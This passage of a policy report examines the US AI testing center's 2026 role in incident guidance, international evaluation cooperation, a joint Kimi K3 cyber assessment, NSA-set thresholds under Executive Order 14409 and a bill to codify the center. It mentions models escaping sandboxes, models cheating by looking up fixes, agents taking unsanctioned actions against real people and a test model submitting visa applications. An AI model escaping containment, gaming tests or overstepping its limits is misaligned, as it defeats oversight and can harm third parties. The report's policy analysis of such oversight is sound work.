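Independent auditors could limit that, and the agencies recommend that developers work with them. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known nonprofits and research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. The critics have a point about sandboxes, since ordinary security firms routinely check test networks for unguarded exits. Judging whether a model is deceptive, however, takes specialist knowledge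 of AI.

The center is part of the intended audience because it evaluates unreleased models, some of which it receives with their safeguards removed. It could set an example by publishing how it contains them.

The guidance came out about three months after the first escapes, which was quick for the center. It has spent much longer on its guidelines for agent security. The security agencies sometimes publish advice without waiting for the center. In May 2026 CISA worked with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand to release advice on adopting AI agents, and it didn't name the center as a partner (CISA, 2026).

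Less has changed for ordinary response teams. NIST's main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, was first published in 2004 and last revised in 2025, before the Action Plan. In November 2026 NIST listed an update to the guide among its areas for future work, along with help for model developers and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Responsibility is hard to assign when one company trains a model, another builds an agent on it and a third gives the agent access to its customers' accounts, because each might expect one of the others to report an incident.

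### Tasks that depend on other agencies

The plan gives the center a part in six other security and research tasks, most of them led by larger agencies. In early December 2026, a list of recent AI news on NIST's website included nothing about these tasks. But the list has only about twenty entries, and the lead agencies would normally make their own announcements, so work on some of the tasks may be well under way.

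Homeland Security leads the information-sharing network for AI threats, with help from the center and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such network not tied to one sector, such as banking, and that layoffs at CISA could make it harder to run. The center could tell members about weaknesses it keeps finding in models. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish such continuous exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to the government. If most of the summer's escapes did use the same route, an early warning from the first company could have let the others close it. But the plan's network is for critical infrastructure, so AI developers might not belong to it. It is also separate from the vulnerability clearinghouse under Executive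 Order 14409.

NIST and the center share the lead with the Defense Department and other security bodies on standards for high-security AI data centers. The data centers are for military and intelligence work, and the plan calls for them to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The center can contribute knowledge of how AI models run and how someone might steal one. It also has a stake in the standards because its classified tests need secure computers.

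The Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Defense Department and the center, leads work on the intelligence agencies' standard for AI assurance. Assurance means evidence that a system works as intended and resists attack. AGORA's copy of the plan places the standard under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the agencies' own policy on AI. The agencies would have to follow such a standard, so the center's advice could become binding on them.

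DARPA leads the research program on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control and robustness, with help from the center and the National Science Foundation. DARPA mostly pays outside teams to solve a defined problem, and its Explainable AI program, which began in 2017, worked on an earlier version of the interpretability problem. The center would be well placed to test the teams' methods. It could plant a backdoor in a model and see whether the teams found it, which would also show whether their methods were ready for use on the Chinese models the center has to assess.

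Five government bodies, including the center, share responsibility for the hackathon, in which American academics are to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use and security flaws. The Gray Swan competition already covers part of the security work and didn't require agreement among five bodies, so the center could reasonably build on it instead of starting again.

The center also works with the intelligence agencies and others to share intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects. This work has no named leader. The center does not gather intelligence itself, but it can help interpret it. For example, if an agency learned how much computing power a Chinese company had used to train an unreleased model, the center could compare that model with ones it has tested and estimate its capabilities. Most of the results would be classified, so the public may never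 learn whether the arrangement works.

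## Work with foreign institutes

The center's work abroad is based on the last of the six functions Lutnick gave it in June 2025. Under that function, the center is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and work with other NIST staff to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

Neither instruction comes with a method, and the center can't negotiate with other governments over their laws. But it can influence the tests those laws rely on. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up outside test conditions, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by NAAIMES, an international network of government testers. EU officials still have to decide what counts as a reproducible test. If they accepted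 the center's methods, an American company could run its tests once and show the results to both the US and the EU.

"Dominance" of standards is harder to achieve. International AI standards come mostly from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two private bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organizations. The American member is ANSI, a private nonprofit. Each country has one vote, and a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. The United States can't win a vote alone, so its best route is to supply text that other countries are willing to adopt. The center doesn't appear to have published any account of its part in the committee's work.

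The center has also adopted the aim of countering Chinese influence in international bodies, which the Action Plan gives to the State and Commerce departments. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the center takes part in the network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The plan uses the same phrase in its instruction to the two departments.

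### A network with a new name

In November 2024, the US Commerce and State departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco, with the AI Safety Institute as chair. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Commerce Secretary Raimondo told the meeting that it wasn't smart to advance AI "as quickly as possible, just because we can", TIME reported.

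The members called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and set four priorities: research on AI safety, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and sharing information widely. According to NIST's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes at Inaugural Convening in San Francisco*, the American hosts also wanted to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", so American worry about foreign rules predates Lutnick.

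Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented details that were not in a text it was given. The testers mainly learned that small differences in method can change the results.

American officials became less cooperative after the change of administration. In February 2025 they left the institute's staff out of the delegation to an AI summit in Paris. The United States then refused to sign the final declaration, and its delegation objected to passages on existential risk, the environment and a role for the United Nations, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that Britain didn't sign either, though China did. Britain went on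 to coordinate the network, so the refusal alone is weak evidence that the Americans were leaving it.

| Date | What the network did | American part |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First meeting, in San Francisco; first joint test | Chair and co-host; helped lead the test |
| July 2025 | Directors' meeting in Vancouver; third joint test | Attended the meeting; not listed among the testers |
| December 2025 | Meeting in San Diego; new name and coordinator | Host |
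| February 2026 | Document on evaluation practices | Contributed, and announced it separately |
| July 2026 | Meeting in Seoul; first guide for evaluators | The guide builds on the center's draft |

The United States was most clearly absent from the network's third and largest test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* shows that the other nine members all took part. They tested AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, using about 1,500 tasks. The two models' highest pass rates on the safety checks in any language were about 57% and 35%. Pass rates had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation. The AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers 23% to 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

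A separate group ran cyber tests, partly on Cybench, a benchmark that the center also used. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the models' scores may have been too low. The center was also finding problems in Cybench logs at about the same time, so its staff would have had much to add.

The center hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. There the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as reflecting "evolving priorities". The United States and Britain had both already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

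### What members agreed on in 2026

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks and five open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, disclose their methods so others can repeat the work, and choose settings that suit the purpose. For example, a test of the worst a criminal could do with a model needs different settings from a test of ordinary use. Members also want evaluators to check transcripts for faults even when money is short, report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and allow for differences between languages and cultures.

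Most testers would accept this advice, but following it is harder. The center has done well on languages, because it asked Kimi K2 Thinking its censorship questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. It does worse on repeatability, because nobody else can run its programming test, PortBench.

The open questions are more revealing, because the answers would affect what governments test and publish. Members had taken up three of them by July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026):

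| Open question | The difficulty | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluators work from a risk model, a theory of how what they measure could lead to harm? | It ties a test to a concrete danger, but not every test measures risk | None listed |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | Money, staff and time are limited | France: start from the decision that the results will inform, and run light tests first |
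| What should evaluators publish? | Details can help others reproduce dangerous capabilities | Canada: publish aims and methods, but withhold weapons data and jailbreak details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Evaluations differ widely | None listed |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, not just models? | The science is unsettled | Singapore: build realistic test settings, and look at how a system reached its result |

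The Canadian paper is the most relevant to the center. If the center followed the paper's advice when testing American models, it would publish the purpose and method of each test but withhold the dangerous answers. At present the public depends on the developers to learn the purpose and method.

### The guide that rests on an American draft

The network finished its first guide for evaluators, on automated tests of language models, at the Seoul meeting in July 2026. The guide refers readers at least ten times to NIST AI 800-2, the center's draft on benchmarks. This is probably the closest the center has come to "dominance" of an international practice. The guide isn't a formal standard, but nine other members have endorsed a method that draws on an American text. If the center never finishes its draft, the other members will have good reason to write a replacement.

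The guide goes further than the San Diego points on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Evaluators adjust the wording of their questions, the time a model may spend reasoning, and other settings until it performs well. If they do this on the questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high, because they will have fitted the settings to those questions. NAAIMES therefore advises setting aside two to five benchmark questions for exploring, then splitting the rest, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

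Scoring only the questions not used for tuning protects the score from one error but increases sampling error. A score of 70% on 500 questions has a 95% interval of about 66% to 74% for the wider class of questions. If only a quarter of the questions (125) count toward the final score, the interval widens to about 62% to 78%. The problem is much worse for small benchmarks. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so a quarter of it would be about ten. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a much smaller share.

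The guide is also narrower than the members planned in 2024. One of the original priorities was a common approach to interpreting test results, but the guide doesn't cover this. Two governments that followed it exactly could get the same score for a model and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous. The guide also excludes tests of safeguards, uplift studies, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave.

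*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a related paper on reading test logs, suggests how the technical work is divided. The network's guide describes it as joint work by the British institute and the center, but twelve of its twenty authors list the British institute and one, Maia Hamin, lists the center. Hamin had co-written the center's post on cheating, so the American contribution was probably useful, though small.

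### Testing Kimi K3 with Britain

The British institute and the center published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. It found the model better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the strongest American models. The two institutes had planned joint testing since April 2024, when their countries signed a memorandum that covered staff exchanges and at least one joint test of a public model, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. For the Kimi K3 assessment, they used a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the British institute had used before, and they calculated each model's combined score with the center's statistical method.

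The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. ExploitBench, built by Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets through a series of milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32% without reaching the final milestone on any flaw, so the score must include credit for partial progress and doesn't mean that K3 can break into a third of browsers.

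In the simulated attack, the testers gave K3 a foothold in a network of about 20 computers and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per model is a small sample for comparing such success rates. If two equally good models succeeded a combined seven times in twenty attempts, one of them would get at least six of those successes by chance about 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of a gap because it also counts the steps completed in failed attempts. K3 trailed the strongest American models on that measure too.

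K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. UK AISI and CAISI warned that its combined cyber score is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license, TechInformed reported.

### Has the United States stepped back?

This record could mean that the United States continued the technical work but dropped the diplomacy. The center hosted the San Diego meeting, wrote the draft underlying the network's guide, and tested K3 with Britain, while the administration kept the institute's experts away from Paris. NIST says the center belongs in the network because its job includes writing guidelines and helping industry with standards, and does not cite the instruction on foreign regulation.

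The administration still has aims for the network's meetings, and it describes them more openly than most members do. NIST promised that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and the British announcement of the same document contains no comparable statement.

The other reading is that the United States gave up leading. Britain now coordinates the network, and UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists British agreements with Australia and Germany. In July 2025 Australia and Canada led the publication of a research agenda on AI-generated content, according to Australia's Department of Industry. The United States had pledged $3.8 million for work on that subject eight months earlier. American officials wrote none of the three papers on the open questions. NIST was told to dominate standards, yet its list of recent AI news oddly omits the Seoul guide while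 including the February document and the K3 test.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The United States was the "inaugural" chair, so another member was going to take over, and the British role is described as one for 2026. The third joint test took place while the AI Safety Institute was losing staff and waiting for a new name and instructions. The British institute's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, shows no fourth network test, so the center hasn't had another chance to join one.

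Work on agents will better show how interested the United States is in cooperation. Members plan to agree next on practices for evaluating agents, and the center can contribute more on this than on most subjects, including its hijacking tests and its work on cheating. Containment would be an obvious topic to add. In 2026, agents in one of the British institute's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and the institute described its security changes on 1 October. That month, the center published its advice on containment with two American agencies and no foreign partner.

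On balance, the technical reading fits the period since December 2025 better, but it overstates how much technical cooperation the United States kept. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of two American models. In 2026 they published their results on GPT-5.5 separately, and their one joint report was about a Chinese model. The partnership lost technical work on American models, the ones on which foreign governments most need a second opinion.

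## The 2026 orders and who decides about frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend American computer systems, in charge of judging when a new American model is dangerous as a hacking tool. The center has been testing models for this danger since 2024, but the NSA sets the threshold for including a model in the government's new review, and the order that created the review doesn't mention the center.

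### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), most of it concerns defending computers against AI-assisted attacks. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen government systems, and the Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws. Section 3 deals with new models and gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a review process:

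| Step | Who acts | Part for Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and design a voluntary framework with developers | The Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Consulted, through NIST's director |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defense officials | Not on the list |
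| Find out whether a particular model is covered | The developer, if it chooses, with "the Federal Government" | Unstated |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Unstated |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early | The developer and the government | Unstated |

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to a few banks and software firms on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. It can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the model's score on the classified benchmark passes the threshold, the developer can give officials access from 1 September, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and officials together choose the banks and firms, which can then use the model to find and fix security holes in their own systems before criminals can use the model. The developer doesn't need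 anyone's approval for the public release.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't set how long they have it before the public does. A month is only slightly longer than the center needs for cyber tests, judging by how long it took to test GLM-5.2.

The order is somewhat unclear about who applies the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director immediately after a clause about where the threshold should be, so the most natural reading is that the director only sets the threshold. The later clause on individual models refers to the federal government in general. The difference may be small in practice, since usually only whoever runs a classified benchmark can read its results.

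The center's formal channel for taking part is NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who has also been the center's acting head since July. But the order gives the Commerce Department a say only in building the process, and drops it from the list of those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

The order also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The government still relies on the center's agreements with five developers for biological and chemical risks, so the center has kept more of its job than the order alone would suggest.

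### The decisions of June

Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But the government has other ways to stop a release, and it was using them within weeks of the order. By mid-June the Commerce Department had imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos for every user. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

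The center is part of the department that imposed the controls, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it was only peripherally involved. Chris Fall, then its director, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. The people who mattered were close to the president and included David Sacks, the former AI adviser, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Bessent as the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

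These accounts depend heavily on unnamed insiders, who tend to present decisions as contests of influence. Still, the accounts fit the written record, which doesn't require anyone to ask for the center's findings or follow them.

The episode also makes the framework look less voluntary. A developer that keeps a model away from the NSA breaks no rule, but it knows that the same government can cut off customers' access to the model overnight, and that a company on good terms with officials might get some warning. That pressure may produce more cooperation than the center's requests ever did. But companies have little idea how much cooperation would be enough, since the export controls have no published connection with the NSA's threshold.

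### Should the NSA set the threshold and apply it?

There are good reasons to keep classified cyber testing at the NSA. A realistic test of whether a model can find serious flaws needs unpublished ones, because the center found in its own logs that some models had looked up the fix. The NSA studies unpublished flaws, and it has staff with clearances and the computers to keep the questions secret. Trump's order also follows an existing division of labor. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, and the center's mandate, as NIST now words it, is to lead "unclassified evaluations".

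Keeping the threshold secret can also help prevent gaming, since a developer that knew the exact threshold and the tasks it applied to could train a model to score just below it.

But the order relies heavily on one agency's number. In the Federation of American Scientists memo *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that this "creates a concentration of authority with no outside validation", because no independent expert could catch mistakes.

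Some mistakes would come from chance alone. Suppose the benchmark has 40 tasks and the threshold is 20 correct. A model that solves such tasks 45% of the time should fail, but it would get 20 or more right in about 32% of tests. A model that solves them 55% of the time should pass, but it would fail about 21% of the time. Doubling both the number of tasks and the threshold would cut the first error rate to about 22%. The real benchmark may be much larger, but models near the threshold will still be hard to classify correctly.

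The NSA could reduce the effect of chance by running more tests. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing is a worse problem, because repeating it increases confidence in a wrong answer. If most of the tasks involved breaking into servers, for instance, a model unusually good at attacking phones could score below the threshold every time. An evaluator using different tasks might notice that ability.

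The NSA also has an interest in the result, because part of its work is breaking into foreign systems and a covered model would be useful for that. Under the framework, it could get such a model before the companies that need to defend themselves. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model during the access period, but outsiders can't check whether the government follows them.

NIST has been in a similar position with the NSA before. In 2006 it published a standard that included a random-number generator the NSA had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST advised against using it in 2013, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this. The researchers could find the weakness because NIST had published the design, but nobody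 outside government can examine a classified benchmark in the same way.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department hire federally funded research centers as independent assessors, much as outside firms check cloud services before agencies may use them. The candidates include MITRE and laboratories at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Because they don't depend on developers' fees, they would have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

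That would make the assessors independent of the companies, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department sponsors these centers. One of Liu's candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' communications and computing center, does its work for the NSA and would be checking its main customer.

The center could do part of the checking more easily. It already runs unclassified cyber tests on models from the leading developers. It could rank the same models on its own benchmarks and tell the three departments where its ranking disagreed with the NSA's, without seeing any classified questions. A disagreement wouldn't prove the NSA wrong, since the classified tasks may well be better, but it would be a reason to investigate. The NSA would keep its secrets but would no longer be the only source of evidence. This seems better than either leaving the order alone or moving the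 benchmark to an office that lacks the people to run it.

Liu's memo also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. The order has no public criteria, although these companies get the most capable models before their competitors do. The criteria would be based on what a company does. One might be that it maintains software that many hospitals rely on. This proposal is easy to accept because writing such criteria is ordinary work for a standards agency, and publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

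### The framework nobody has published

The three departments finished close to the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day. The official who confirmed this did not describe the framework's contents. In November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, so the developers at that meeting may know terms that the public doesn't.

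The center has some part in the framework, but its exact role is unclear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) mentioned in October that the center "plays a role" in it, and Transformer had earlier relayed a report that the role would be "crucial". Neither explained what the role was. The most likely possibility is that the center tests models alongside the NSA, since it already has working relations with the developers. It would then influence the evidence but not the threshold.

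### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 AI executives joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump has called it "morally binding" and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

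Some of that has since become more specific. Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House said six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. This order is odd because auditors need something to audit against. For the first month, each company and its auditor will have to agree on what to examine, and the standards may end up describing whatever they chose.

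The six companies in the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Four of them also have testing agreements with the center, but Meta and Nvidia have no announced agreement. Microsoft has an agreement with the center but isn't one of the six.

The Super Intelligence Force is in charge of the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

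At its first meeting the Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". The center tests models in the first two areas, and it had just helped write the government's advice on containing AI agents, which is relevant to the third. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and vice chair of the Force, is to build a system through which developers warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The center's guidance on notifying the government about such incidents came out a day after the charter.

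The Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Without rules of its own, the Force would have to punish a company through another agency's powers, such as export controls or government contracts.

None of these arrangements gives the center a public role in deciding anything:

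| Arrangement | Date in 2026 | Who is in charge | The center's announced part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, with the NSA's director setting the threshold | Not named; Commerce consulted through NIST |
| Voluntary framework | Final by 3 August | The same three departments | Unspecified role, according to Reuters |
| White House accord | 29 September | Clayton and Cairncross | None |
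| Super Intelligence Force | Charter adopted 15 October | Clayton, as chair | None |

The center's most natural role would be to write the minimum standards due in January. NIST already writes voluntary standards for industry, and the incident guidance covers monitoring, containment and reporting. But the administration doesn't appear to have publicly assigned the work to the center, and two months is a short time for an office that has had a benchmark draft open since January.

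### Who runs the center

On 9 November, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that the center had no head and that the administration was drawing it closer to the White House. The German edition's headline added that the center was publishing no reports. The Associated Press had made similar points a day earlier. Some of these points hold up better than others.

Raman is the acting director, so "leaderless" goes too far, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. Someone in that position can sign documents but is less likely than a full-time director to argue at length with the Treasury secretary about a model. The events of June suggest that such arguments decide what happens to frontier models.

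The pause seems to cover only the center's reports on American models, so the claim about reports is too broad. The center issued its incident guidance with the NSA and CISA three weeks before the Euronews story, and NIST released the center's draft on uplift studies two weeks after it.

The pause has lasted longer than its stated reason seems to justify. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized a Wall Street Journal report that the pause was to last while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. A few weeks' pause was a reasonable precaution, since a public score on a model's hacking skills could undercut an unfinished classified process. The framework was final in early August. Either the administration counts the work since then as part of carrying out the order, or the temporary pause has become normal.

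The report of closer ties to the White House has the best support. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and to Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier, so the arrangement goes back to the spring. Two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office, which may well be the same change. The two accounts come from different people.

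A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which is plausible given how the export controls came about. If the center's problem in June was that decision-makers didn't have to listen to it, having its senior staff work near them is one way to fix that. Some supporters also expect the move to bring the center more prominence and money.

Both reports omit a further advantage. The NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross about the threshold but need not consult Commerce. Through the two officials, the center's experts could influence the one decision from which the order left out their department.

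However, a tester whose results could embarrass a company that officials favor, or damage one that has fallen out with the president, should have some distance from those officials. Transformer reported that Collin Burns lost the director's job partly because of the White House's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the industry, but officials could just as easily make them harsher. Publishing short findings on American models again would do more to protect the center's credibility than moving three desks back to the Commerce Department.

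### The bill to put the center into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

The bill would leave the center's tasks much as they are. Transformer, which calls it the AI Security and Innovation Act, says it would let the center continue its present work with more stability and a little more money. Neither account mentions any new power to demand models from companies, and the center would still have no vote on the NSA's threshold. Permanence could matter for hiring, though, because the center has some of the strongest technical staff in the government, including Paul Christiano, who once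 led alignment work at OpenAI, and people with such skills have other job offers.

According to Transformer, the center's budget of about $15 million this year consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, so the center could still receive $10 million a year. Even the full $20 million would be less than the $26 million that the Institute for Progress allowed for a cut-down version of the center's work.

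Obernolte himself called the figure insufficient. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center can hire. He told the committee that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher number but worried about endangering the bill. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that keeps new bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

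The Associated Press put the center's $10 million at about an eighth of the budget of Britain's institute, and Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's $15 million. Both comparisons imply British funding of about $80 million to $90 million.

The bill also orders a study of whether the center needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST, either for another part of Commerce or to become a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have talked of moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department because they worry that Commerce's job of promoting business could conflict with finding fault in American products. Energy is the strongest candidate of the three because it already has nuclear expertise, supercomputers and agreements with AI companies. But developers give the center their unreleased models voluntarily, and some might be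 less willing to give them to a department that designs weapons.

A larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the center license the private organizations that audit AI models. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. Licensing would give the center its first real authority and settle who checks the auditors, which the White House accord leaves open. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reported that this had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

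The smaller bill seems to have had no vote in the full House since June. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first.
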